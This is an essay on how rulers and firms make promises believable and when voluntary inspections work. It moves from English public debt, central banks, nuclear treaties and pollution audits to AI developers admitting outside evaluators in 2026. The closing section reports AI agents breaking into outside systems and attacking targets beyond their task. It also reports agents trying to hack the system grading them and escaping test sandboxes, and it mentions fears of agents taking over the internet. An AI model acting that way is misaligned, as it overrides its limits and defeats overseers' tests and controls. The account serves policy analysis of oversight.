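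This argument faced a test in 1710, when the rival Tories took over the ministry and then won a landslide in the Commons. Bank of England shares fell by 20% between July and November, and the rate on new government loans rose. The next year the government converted short-term navy debts into shares in the new South Sea Company without the creditors' agreement. All this happened with the supposed constitutional safeguards in place. Using a small number of loans, Stasavage estimates that borrowing rates were about two percentage points lower under complete Whig control than under complete Tory control. His later work, *Partisan politics and public debt* (Stasavage, 2007), concludes that the financial revolution became secure only in 1715, when one party friendly to creditors took unchecked control.

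A veto protects a promise only when the person who holds it wants the promise kept, so dividing power is not enough to make a promise believable. In France, one proposal of 1715 for a more limited monarchy was meant to make it easier to repudiate the royal debt. Stasavage applies the same reasoning to the Bank of England, whose privileges gave creditors real protection only because their allies usually held enough power in Parliament to stop anyone from revoking those privileges.

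It is also debatable whether the Crown bound itself. William resisted giving Parliament a say over new public debt until 1693, when he urgently needed money for the war and one of his customs grants was about to expire. That looks closer to Elster's view that people in politics try to bind others. Still, the state William headed became far stronger. *Institutions* puts government spending at about 2.2% of national income between 1600 and 1688, and more than 10% soon afterwards, nearly all of it for war. Koyama (2026), in *Political and Institutional Development in England*, cites research that finds eighteenth-century England was the only country in Europe to combine a powerful state with strong constraints on the executive.

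### Extending the vote

William bargained with people who had money to offer, but the European elites who extended the vote in the nineteenth century gave power to poorer people who were likely to tax them.

In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000), Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that elites gave the poor the vote to solve a commitment problem. Suppose the poor could gain 100 by revolting, but only this year, while they are organised and the army is unreliable. The elite offers them 20 a year for the next ten years. The poor know the payments will stop next year, once the danger has passed, so the offer is worth only 20 to them and they revolt. If they get the vote instead, they can keep the payments going themselves. Ten years of 20 is worth more to them than the 100 from revolting, so they have no reason to revolt, and the elite keeps its property.

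In the model, a threat of revolution that comes and goes should lead the elite to extend the vote. A constant threat may not, because the elite has to keep paying the poor anyway, so the poor can believe its promise to do so. Acemoglu and Robinson use this to explain why Germany, which had a strong and lasting socialist movement, got a welfare state well before full democracy. For Britain, they point to the unrest before the Reform Act of 1832, which the prime minister, Earl Grey, openly defended as a way to prevent revolution.

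Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico (2004), in *Why Did the Elites Extend the Suffrage?*, argue that divisions within the elite can lead it to extend the vote, even without a threat of revolution. Suppose there are 100 voters and a budget of 100. A politician can spend it on favours for 51 voters, worth about 2 each, or on sewers worth 1.5 to everybody. The favours win the election, but the other 49 voters get nothing. A voter who can't be sure of receiving a favour therefore expects only 1 on average, less than the sewers would provide. If the electorate doubles to 200, the same budget buys a majority of 101 people favours worth only about 1 each, so the sewers win. Members of the old elite may therefore vote to let the others in. Lizzeri and Persico find support in Britain, where politicians moved away from patronage and towns spent more on public health as the electorate grew.

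Unrest at home is a poor way to test these theories against each other, because people may riot when they think reform is coming. In *Workers of the World, Unite!*, Toke Aidt and Peter Jensen (2014) instead measured the threat by revolutions in neighbouring countries. Between 1820 and 1938, European governments were more likely to extend the vote after such revolutions. This is good evidence for the threat theory, although news of a foreign revolution spreads ideas as well as fear. It also doesn't rule out the other explanation, since an elite that is already split may need only a small fright to extend the vote.

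The vote is an unusual limit on rulers because the people who gain from it also gain the means to defend it, but they can still lose it. France gave all adult men the vote in 1848, and in 1850 its conservative assembly used a residence rule to take it away from nearly a third of them. From 1890, states in the American South used literacy tests and poll taxes to take the vote from most Black voters, even though the federal constitution had guaranteed their right to it for twenty years. The federal government had by then stopped enforcing that right, and for decades nobody able to punish these open violations was willing to do so.

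### Independent central banks

More recently and more deliberately, governments have given up the power to set interest rates. In *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, Kenneth Rogoff (1985) proposed that a government appoint a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does, to escape the inflation problem that Barro and Gordon described.

In the earlier example, where inflation settled at 4% and society's loss was 8, a banker who gives inflation twice the public's weight will choose 2%. The public still expects the inflation it gets, but society's loss falls to 2. A banker who gives inflation four times the public's weight will choose 1%, and the loss falls to 0.5.

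In Rogoff's model, the best central banker dislikes inflation more than society does, but not without limit. The model includes unexpected shocks, such as a jump in the price of oil, and a banker who cared only about prices would let unemployment soar to hold them steady. Delegation therefore means the public has to accept somewhat worse recessions in exchange for lower inflation the rest of the time.

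In *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance* (1993), Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers compared 16 rich countries between 1955 and 1988 and found that those with more independent central banks had lower and steadier inflation. Inflation averaged around 3% in West Germany and Switzerland, which had the most independent banks, and between 7% and 9% in New Zealand and Spain, which had some of the least. They found no matching difference in growth or unemployment, so independence seemed to have almost no economic downside.

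But a correlation across 16 countries is weak evidence. The Germans remembered the hyperinflation of 1923, and a public that hates inflation may both demand an independent bank and punish any government that lets prices rise. Adam Posen argued in *Declarations Are Not Enough* (1995) that a strong financial sector produces both the independent bank and the low inflation, which is similar to Stasavage's argument about the Whigs. A bank that is independent in law may also not be independent in practice. In *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes* (1992), Alex Cukierman, Steven Webb and Bilin Neyapti found that legal independence went with low inflation in industrial countries but not in developing ones, where how often governments replaced the head of the bank was a more useful measure.

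Central bank independence is much easier to undo in some places than in others. Britain's parliament could repeal the Bank of England's independence with an ordinary act, and the 1998 law already lets the Treasury give the Bank instructions in extreme economic circumstances. The European Central Bank's independence rests on a treaty that can be changed only if every member state agrees. A government that can repeal the law or dismiss the banker still faces the temptation that independence was meant to remove, but it has to take one of those steps before acting on it.

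Turkey shows what can happen when a ruler overrides the central bank. President Erdoğan, who held that high interest rates cause inflation, dismissed three central bank governors in under two years. The third, Naci Ağbal, lost his job in March 2021, two days after raising the main rate by two percentage points. The currency fell sharply when markets reopened, but Erdoğan did not back down. Inflation passed 80% the following year. Market pressure took two years to change the policy, with Erdoğan appointing a team that raised rates steeply only after the 2023 election.

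US law lets a president remove a governor of the Federal Reserve only "for cause". In August 2025 President Trump, who had been demanding lower interest rates, announced that he was firing Governor Lisa Cook over alleged mortgage fraud, which she denied. No president had tried this before. Cook sued, and the Supreme Court left her in her post while it considered the case. In January 2026 the Fed's chair, Jerome Powell, disclosed that federal prosecutors had subpoenaed the Fed over his testimony about building renovations, and called the investigation a pretext for pressure over interest rates. How well a rule allowing dismissal for misconduct protects central bankers depends on how well courts can tell real misconduct from an excuse.

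### Nuclear inspection

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 requires countries without nuclear weapons to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that they don't divert civil nuclear material to bombs. The treaty doesn't require inspections of the five nuclear powers it recognises: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. All five have voluntarily let the agency into some of their civil facilities.

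The nuclear-weapon states had commercial and diplomatic reasons to accept international inspections. During negotiations over the Non-Proliferation Treaty, West Germany, Japan and others objected that inspections would burden their nuclear industries and might expose trade secrets, while American and British competitors would face neither problem. In December 1967 President Johnson offered to open American nuclear facilities to the International Atomic Energy Agency, except those with direct national security significance, and Britain made a similar offer. France, the Soviet Union and China followed over the next two decades.

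These "voluntary offers" commit governments to very little. Each government chooses which facilities are eligible and can withdraw any of them. The agency picks a few to inspect, and it prefers to spend its limited budget on countries that might be building a first bomb. Inspecting an American power station could not show that the United States was not making nuclear weapons, because it already has them. Governments made the offers to share the burden of inspection and persuade other countries to sign.

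In the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By mid-1991 they had eliminated 2,692 of them. Each side could send inspectors to the other's declared sites at short notice, up to 20 times a year at first. American inspectors also lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia and checked what left it, because the factory still made a permitted long-range missile whose first stage looked much like a banned missile's. Soviet inspectors did the same at a rocket plant in Utah. Each side could punish a breach by rebuilding its own missiles.

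The treaty provided for inspections only in its first thirteen years, so they ended in 2001, but the ban had no end date. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a forbidden cruise missile. According to American intelligence, Russia had flown the missile well beyond 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for certain other kinds of missile, and then over shorter distances from a mobile launcher, so that each test appeared to comply by itself. Russia denied this and accused the United States of other breaches, including placing missile-defence launchers in Romania that Russia said could fire cruise missiles. Russia displayed the disputed weapon in 2019, but the United States said a display could not show how far it flew. The United States gave notice and left the treaty that August.

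The end of inspections was at most part of the cause, because inspections covered only declared sites and a country that wanted to cheat could have tested elsewhere. Both governments had also come to value the treaty less, partly because China, which had never joined, was building large numbers of the missiles that the two had given up.

### Conditions that recur

Three conditions were present when these limits held, and at least one was missing or weak when they failed:

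1. Somebody outside the ruler's control could punish a breach and wanted to. Parliament could let William's taxes lapse, and Washington could rebuild its missiles. The federal government could have protected Black voters in the South in 1890, but it had lost the will.
2. The ruler needed the other side again and again. William had to return to Parliament for money almost every year. A single large grant for life, of the kind James II received, would have removed most of his reason to cooperate.
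3. Others could see a breach and agree that it was one. A missed interest payment is hard to dispute. The range of a missile is much harder to establish, and so is the real reason for firing a central banker.

An emergency can lead a ruler to accept a limit or to break one. William III accepted a limit because he needed other people's money to fight a war. A ruler who needs money and can seize it may break a limit instead, as Charles I did in 1640 when he took £130,000 of bullion that merchants had stored in the Tower of London.

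The voluntary nuclear offers fit this pattern badly. No other country could do much to punish a nuclear power for removing a reactor from the list, and removing one wouldn't count as a breach. Yet the offers have lasted for decades, through several crises that ended stricter agreements, probably because they burden the nuclear powers so little that those powers have had little reason to withdraw them.

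## Do inspections work when the inspected company agrees to them?

A limit can last for decades without achieving much, and the nuclear powers' voluntary offers to accept inspections may be an example. Companies have let inspectors in too, and researchers can sometimes measure the effect, for instance on a factory's pollution or accident rate. The results range from very good to slightly harmful, depending largely on who hires the inspector and whether anyone acts on a bad report.

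### Pollution audits in Gujarat

In most industries a company chooses and pays its own auditor, so an auditor who reports too many problems risks losing the client. The best test of how much this matters is described in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat to try a different arrangement.

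Since 1996 a court order has required many of Gujarat's dirtier plants to file a yearly pollution audit. Under the ordinary system, each plant hired an auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year, measure what came out of its pipes and chimneys, and report to the plant and the regulator. The safeguards were strict on paper. Auditors needed relevant degrees and a new certificate every two years, they could serve the same plant for at most three years in a row, and they could lose their certificate for filing a false report.

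Hardly anyone trusted the reports. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant in the study, cost roughly 40,000 rupees (about $800). Plants paid 24,000 on average, and people in the business said a report could be bought for 10,000 to 15,000. At those prices, many auditors can't have been taking all the measurements. The regulator gave the reports little more than a cursory look, and the plants went to court, unsuccessfully, to end the audits because the regulator wasn't following up on them.

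The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. For two years, about half of them had to use a new system:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant could not pick another.
- The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, whatever the report said.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
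- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

The other plants carried on as before. Towards the end, the engineers also rechecked a sample of these plants without warning the auditors, so the researchers could compare reported and actual pollution under both systems.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the legal limit for particles in chimney smoke. According to the rechecks, only 41% did. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the rechecks. If plants had been cleaning up just enough to comply, the rechecks would have clustered in that range too. Some plants were also much cleaner than their auditors reported, probably because it was cheaper to write down a plausible number than to measure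 the real one.

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut this by roughly 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly at the plants in the new one, so the reform changed how auditors behaved and did not merely attract more honest firms.

Plants in the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their pollution averaged 0.21 standard deviations below the comparison group's. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary between plants.) J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by the research network behind the study, describes this as a 28% cut in air and water pollution. But nearly all of the improvement was in water, and the effect on air was too small to distinguish from zero. A few extremely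 dirty plants in the comparison group also account for much of the average difference. Capping the top 1% of readings cuts the effect to 0.11, although Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think those readings were real.

The share of readings within the legal limit barely rose, because the dirtiest plants made almost all of the cuts in pollution. Honest reports led plants to clean up mainly where a serious penalty was likely. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the electricity less than 10% of the time when it found a plant at less than 1.5 times the limit, but more than 70% of the time when a plant was at more than ten times the limit.

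The experiment can't show which part of the package mattered most, because every plant in the new system got all of it. Higher fees alone probably wouldn't have worked. Auditors earned about 21,000 rupees more per audit under the new system, but doing the work properly cost them about 26,000 more, so an auditor who cared only about this year's profit would have taken the higher fee and kept making up numbers. The rechecks made it risky to do so. Reported pollution also jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped too. This evidence is weaker because it compares one year with another rather than two randomly chosen groups.

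gulzar05 (2015), a blogger on Indian policy, calls the old system a straw man, since it hardly takes a long and expensive experiment to show that auditors do better when the audited firm doesn't select and pay them. That may be true, but Duflo and colleagues knew of no other market in which the audited company did not hire its auditor directly, so the obvious reform was also a rare one. Gujarat adopted random assignment across the state in 2015.

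The law required the plants in Gujarat to be audited. Their only real freedom was to choose the auditor, and that was enough to make the reports nearly useless. Companies that set up their own inspections have much more freedom.

### The chemical industry's Responsible Care

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Over the 1980s the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%, and most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another. In 1989 the industry's main American trade association responded with Responsible Care, a code of more than 100 management practices that every member had to adopt.

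Members set their own targets and graded their own progress. The code required them to reduce waste but did not specify by how much, so a company could arguably comply by using less office paper. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association had never expelled a member for falling short.

King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), followed about 3,600 chemical plants from 1987 to 1996. Companies that polluted more than others in their line of business were more likely to join Responsible Care, the industry's self-regulation program. In one analysis, members then improved more slowly than non-members. A stricter analysis of whether companies changed course after joining or leaving found no clear difference, but so few joined or left that it could easily have missed one. The whole industry cut its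 toxic emissions by nearly half over the period, so a member could truthfully have advertised a large improvement since joining, whether or not membership had helped.

It is hard to tell what effect the programme had because companies chose whether to join. The programme would look less effective than it was if companies joined because they were struggling to cut pollution and wanted advice, and more effective than it was if they joined because they were about to clean up anyway.

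Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to get around this by looking for reasons to join that were unrelated to the plant being studied. If local pressure on a company's New Jersey plant persuades the company to join, its Louisiana plant becomes a member too, although nothing in Louisiana has changed. If the Louisiana plant then pollutes more or less than similar non-members, the programme is the likely cause, unless the company responded to the pressure by moving its dirtiest production there. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxic pollution by 15.9%, roughly the amount the industry normally cuts in four years.

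The exact number is open to some doubt. *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, an earlier draft by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger that covered fewer plants, found no difference on average in most of its tests and an increase of 7–9% in a few. The evidence that membership failed to reduce pollution is much stronger than the evidence that it increased pollution. In the draft's raw figures, members' toxic air pollution per employee fell by 11.8% a year during the 1990s, compared with 2.6% for non-members, but this advantage disappeared when the two economists compared similar plants.

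Membership does appear to have reduced accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimated that it prevented about 3 accidents a year per 100 plants, a fall of 69%. Matching members with similar non-members gave a lower estimate of 0.66 per 100, so the size of the effect is uncertain, though both methods found a reduction. Members may have followed the parts of the code that were in their interest anyway, since an accident wrecks a company's own equipment and injures its own staff, while most of the harm from routine pollution falls on other people.

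From 2005 the association required members to get certified by an outside auditor, but there is little sign that this worked. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2019) compared 821 plants before and after the change and found no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no effect on accidents across 1,136 plants. Serious accidents are rare, so a modest improvement could have escaped notice. But members hired their own certifiers, as the plants in Gujarat had, and the certifiers mainly checked whether a company had the right management system, not whether it polluted less.

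Responsible Care did seem to help its members in another way. When one chemical company has an accident, others often suffer too. Barnett and King found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that this spillover harm grew after a major industry crisis and shrank once the programme began. Companies got some of the protection they wanted without having to pollute less.

### The nuclear operators' institute

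The American nuclear industry had a similar scare in March 1979, when a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Within the year, the electricity companies that owned reactors had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which they fund and run, to inspect one another's plants. The federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* describes a board of 12 chief executives and 2 presidents from the member companies.

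INPO has been far tougher in practice than Responsible Care, though it sounds no more independent on paper. The political scientist Joseph Rees explained the difference in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). INPO sends a team to each plant, including experienced staff from other companies, to watch people work, question managers and then grade the plant. The public never sees the grades, but Rees describes an annual meeting where INPO's president showed the chief executives how every company had done, by name, so an executive with a bad grade was exposed in front of the people whose opinion he probably cared about most.

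Those people also had money at stake. Under federal law, if an accident at any American reactor causes more damage than its owner's insurance covers, every other reactor owner must help pay, and the bill can exceed $100 million per reactor. Devanney, a blogger scornful of the federal regulator, argues that this made the companies one another's insurers, and that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. According to *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026), insurers use INPO's standards to decide whether to cover a reactor and what to charge.

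INPO is backed by a regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, that can close a plant. King and Lenox report that INPO had twice passed its findings to the Commission, which ordered a shutdown in one case. INPO's influence was much weaker without this threat. It criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, to little effect. In 1987 the Commission closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then bluntly told the company's directors that top management was at fault, and within months the president and the chairman were leaving.

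INPO's effect is hard to measure. Camacho cites a 1998 MIT study that concluded INPO's work led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full power. But the government also tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island. Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram found in *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency* (2012) that reactors also ran about 10% better after states opened their electricity markets to competition and a few companies bought up many of the plants. Every company with a working reactor belongs to INPO, so there are no non-members for comparison.

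INPO has missed problems too. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten through more than six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. The leak had gone on for years, through several rounds of INPO visits.

### Accountants and boiler inspectors

Voluntary inspection is much older than either of these programmes. *Agency Problems, Auditing, and the Theory of the Firm* (Watts and Zimmerman, 1983) traced business audits back to the English merchant guilds and early trading companies, whose members chose fellow members to check the officers' accounts. Britain required many companies to have audits from 1844 to 1856 and again from 1900, and plenty of companies kept their auditors in between. The accounting scholar George Benston found that 82% of companies on the New York Stock Exchange had outside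 auditors in 1926, several years before federal law required them.

This is good evidence that investors value audits and that managers will accept them to please investors, as Jensen and Meckling's theory predicts, but it is weak evidence that the audits were accurate. It may also matter that in the early companies the owners chose the auditors and the managers were the ones under suspicion.

Boiler owners had an even simpler reason to want honest inspections, since an explosion could destroy the factory and kill the people in it. After a boiler exploded at a Mannheim brewery in 1865, about twenty owners in the German state of Baden formed an association whose engineers would inspect their boilers. Others copied it, and in the 1870s Prussia began to exempt members of such associations from state inspection. Their successors are the TÜV companies, which now certify products ranging from cars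 to medical devices.

The same institution can do much worse when a client mainly wants a certificate. In 2018 engineers from TÜV Süd certified that a mining dam at Brumadinho in Brazil was stable. It collapsed the following January and killed 270 people. Brazilian prosecutors say the dam's owner, Vale, had dropped another consultancy that would not certify the dam. TÜV Süd denies legal responsibility.

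Arthur Andersen, which audited the Texas energy company Enron, is the best-known case of an auditor with excellent access and the wrong incentives. It was one of the world's five biggest accounting firms, and it had staff working permanently inside Enron's headquarters. In 2000 Enron paid it $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work. Andersen's partners met in February 2001 to discuss whether Enron was too risky, noted that the fees might reach $100 million a year, and kept Enron as a client. When one of Andersen's own accounting experts kept objecting to Enron's methods, Enron complained and Andersen took him off the account. In November 2001 Enron admitted that it had overstated its profits by nearly $600 million over four years, and in December it went bankrupt.

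Watts and Zimmerman argued that a large audit firm's reputation keeps it honest, because a scandal over one client could drive away all the others. Enron brought in well under 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, and within a year of Enron's bankruptcy Andersen had given up auditing public companies and was finished as a major firm. But Enron was the most important client of the partners in Houston, and their careers depended on keeping it. They made the decisions and collected most of the benefit, while the whole firm risked ruin.

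Congress responded in 2002 by moving the choice of auditor from managers to independent directors and by creating a body to inspect the auditors themselves. The company still pays the auditor. Three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission told Congress that companies should have to change auditors regularly, but Congress did not require it. Inspecting the auditors seems to have helped. *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) compared auditors in countries that allowed American inspections with auditors in countries that blocked them. It found that auditors in countries that allowed inspections were more likely to warn that a client might fail or had weak financial controls.

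### What separates the successes from the failures

The inspections that worked were those where the company could not replace its inspector. No single nuclear plant can swap INPO for a milder inspector, and no plant in the Gujarat experiment could change its auditor. Enron could have replaced Andersen, and both firms knew it. Whether the inspector was an outsider does not explain the difference, since Responsible Care's certifiers were outsiders and had no measurable effect, while INPO belongs to the industry it inspects. Duflo and colleagues cite similar evidence from a comparison of two credit rating agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by those companies and the other by investors. The gap between their ratings was wider where the agency paid by the companies had more business at stake.

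An honest report is also useful only if someone will act on it. Gujarat's plants cleaned up where they expected the regulator to punish them, and Peach Bottom's managers ignored INPO until the Commission closed the plant. In the nuclear industry, this pressure from the regulator may be starting to weaken. Camacho reports that the Commission plans to inspect plants less, on the grounds that the industry's own safety culture is so strong, but if Rees is right, that culture was strong partly because of the Commission.

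Inspections also work better when the company itself would suffer from the problem the inspector is looking for. Boiler and reactor owners stood to lose their own property. Chemical companies stood to lose much less from the pollution they released, and their programme failed on pollution.

Only the Gujarat experiment assigned inspections at random, so it deserves more weight than the rest. But it lasted only two years and covered pollutants that any competent engineer can measure. Rechecking is harder when experts disagree about what to measure, as they often do about AI. In every other case, the companies chose to accept inspection, and they may already have differed from those that refused. The well-known cases are also a biased sample. Enron is well known because it collapsed, whereas a lax audit of a company that survived would probably never have come to light.

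Researchers may soon be able to compare companies that take part in INPO with companies that don't. Dozens of new companies want to build reactors in the United States, and Camacho found that only one of the nine in a federal pilot scheme had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. One of the others said it was too early to commit. But if the more careful companies are the ones that join, researchers won't be able to tell how much of any difference in accident records is due to INPO.

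## Why did AI developers let outside evaluators in?

American reactor owners founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) within a year of the accident at Three Mile Island. AI developers had their own scare in July 2026. They had already been letting outsiders test their models for about three years, but in the two months after the scare they promised much deeper access. Several explanations fit that timing, including sincere alarm and an upcoming sale of shares.

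### From early tests to the summer of 2026

The first outside tests looked for one dangerous ability, that of a model to copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Barnes's *Safety evaluations and standards for AI* describes how the team that became METR tested for this by giving a model tools for running code and using the internet. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, promised the White House that independent experts would help test their models before release. OpenAI later offered the US AI Safety Institute, a government testing body, early access to its next model, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models*.

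Anthropic had gone further by the spring of 2026. In a video recorded on 15 May, Wiblin (2026) described a tester who had recently spent three weeks inside the company, told to imagine being an evil Claude. Embedded testing there therefore began before that summer's events, so those events can explain only why it grew and became a public promise.

In June the US government became much more involved. Khan notes in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) that OpenAI published a blueprint for federal rules on 2 June, a day after a White House executive order on advanced AI. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. An analysis in Lawfare later described the result as a licensing system in practice, although the executive order had disclaimed any licensing requirement.

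Then, on 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. According to *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, the agents attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group, and tried to hack the system that was grading them. The disclosure prompted Anthropic to check 141,006 of its own test runs. Mondaq's *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds For Organizations Deploying AI Agents* reports that Anthropic found six in which Claude models, having been told they were in a simulation, reached the open internet and broke into real organisations' systems.

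On 28 July, between those two disclosures, employees of the leading companies published an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier". thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* puts the number of signers at 1,224, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist. Both companies endorsed the letter. The signers wanted the option of slowing down later, but they did not ask for an immediate slowdown or for outside evaluators.

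In September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and publicly warned that AI could cause human extinction. Amodei published his essay on 12 September, and the same day OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to give independent evaluators employee-level access too. Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support. President Trump did not, and The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* reports that within 72 hours he had called AI fear a "hoax".

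### Amodei's argument

Amodei gives two reasons for changing his mind. First, AI had been improving much faster since about the start of the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. Second, he feared that within 6 to 12 months a group of agents as badly behaved as OpenAI's, but more capable, could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers.

He thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because researchers could learn little about the dangers from models that weak. He now thinks an extra year or two of research could greatly reduce the risk. He wants companies to improve their models more slowly, but not to stop training them.

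This requires a way to check that companies are taking the time they promised. Published reports can't provide that check. Anthropic's run to hundreds of pages, but Amodei admits that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". In *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, Ball (2026) focuses on this line and adds that a company's account of its own incidents can be incomplete without anyone lying, because an employee decides where the account ends.

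Amodei proposes putting outside evaluators inside the company. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as writing that they could check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether the company follows the practices it claims. They would have desks, badges and company laptops, talk directly to staff, and examine how Anthropic trains its models as well as the finished models. They would publish without Anthropic's editorial control. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) explains that the company could remove sensitive information, but not a finding that was merely unfavourable.

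Amodei also wants laws, but he expects them to take too long, so he thinks companies should agree on standards in the meantime. His plan starts with embedded evaluators. Companies in democratic countries would next coordinate limits on the pace of progress, and he wants the government to grant an antitrust waiver for this. Democracies would then seek agreements with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the first step, and it called on governments to require the same of its rivals.

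This is a strong case for letting someone else write the report. It is a weaker case that pacing would work, because an evaluator also needs an agreed speed to check against. Amodei compares his proposed speed limit on AI self-improvement to the SALT treaties on nuclear missiles. The New Indian Express objects that satellites could count missiles, but nobody has built a gauge for self-improvement, and from outside, a data centre training a new model looks just like one answering users' questions. An embedded evaluator could at least tell those two apart. Infobae notes that the only step Anthropic promised to take alone was to let others watch it, which isn't the same as slowing down.

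In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei turned the plan into a five-part outline for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full self-improvement, and pacing. thezvi highlights his remark that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

### The cartel charge and Sacks's reply

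Trump asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. A cynical answer is that they seek regulation that makes them richer. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries usually acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. The New Indian Express applies his argument to Amodei's plan.

Amodei's second step can look like a cartel, a group of competitors who agree to hold back for their own profit. If all the leading companies slow down together, each can spend less on research and still keep its position. Amodei writes that coordinated pacing would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

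The charge doesn't fit the first step, which needs no agreement between competitors and limits nobody's output. On the second step, Amodei asked for the waiver openly and wants the government involved, while price-fixers normally need secrecy. That only partly answers the charge, because governments have sometimes run what amounted to cartels, as the United States did with airline fares until 1978. Evaluators could even make a bad agreement last longer. Cartels often collapse because members cheat, and an inspector who can confirm that everyone is slowing down removes that problem, whether or not the slowdown is good for the public.

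David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, replied to Amodei that companies are already free to slow down. ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* discussed his reply and whether product liability, the threat of lawsuits over harm, would be enough by itself.

The usual answer to Sacks is that a company loses more and achieves less by slowing down alone than by slowing down with its rivals. Suppose there are two companies, and each one that slows down makes the world safer by an amount worth 10 to each of them. A company that slows down alone loses 15 in sales to its rival, so it ends up 5 worse off. If both slow down, each gains 20 in safety and loses only 5 in sales, so each ends up 15 better off. But a company whose rival has slowed down can do even better by racing ahead, because it gains 10 in safety and 15 in sales. Both would therefore want an agreement to slow down and somebody to check that it is kept.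 Amodei answers that liability should stay in place but is not enough without regulation.

Still, Sacks has a point. A worried company can slow down alone, though how far depends on how much it can lose and is willing to lose. Anthropic has done so at least once. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that it held back its Mythos model for four months, by Amodei's account on safety grounds.

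### The White House Accord

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the president's new name for AI. Republic World's *'Morally Binding' But Voluntary* reproduces most of the text. Each company that trains and deploys frontier models is to have four layers of "controls and audits":

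1. Internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and in use. These cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and are also meant to stop models from hacking into systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and makes sure the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work.
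4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company fixes what they find.

The signers added that it may eventually "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", but that they would carry them out regardless. Trump called the accord morally binding. Infosecurity Magazine notes that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it names no common auditor or testing method. Each company can therefore choose its own auditor, as the plants in Gujarat did under the old system.

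The four layers also require much less than Amodei and Altman had promised 17 days earlier. They don't include employee-like access or a public report, and they don't require anyone to slow down. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

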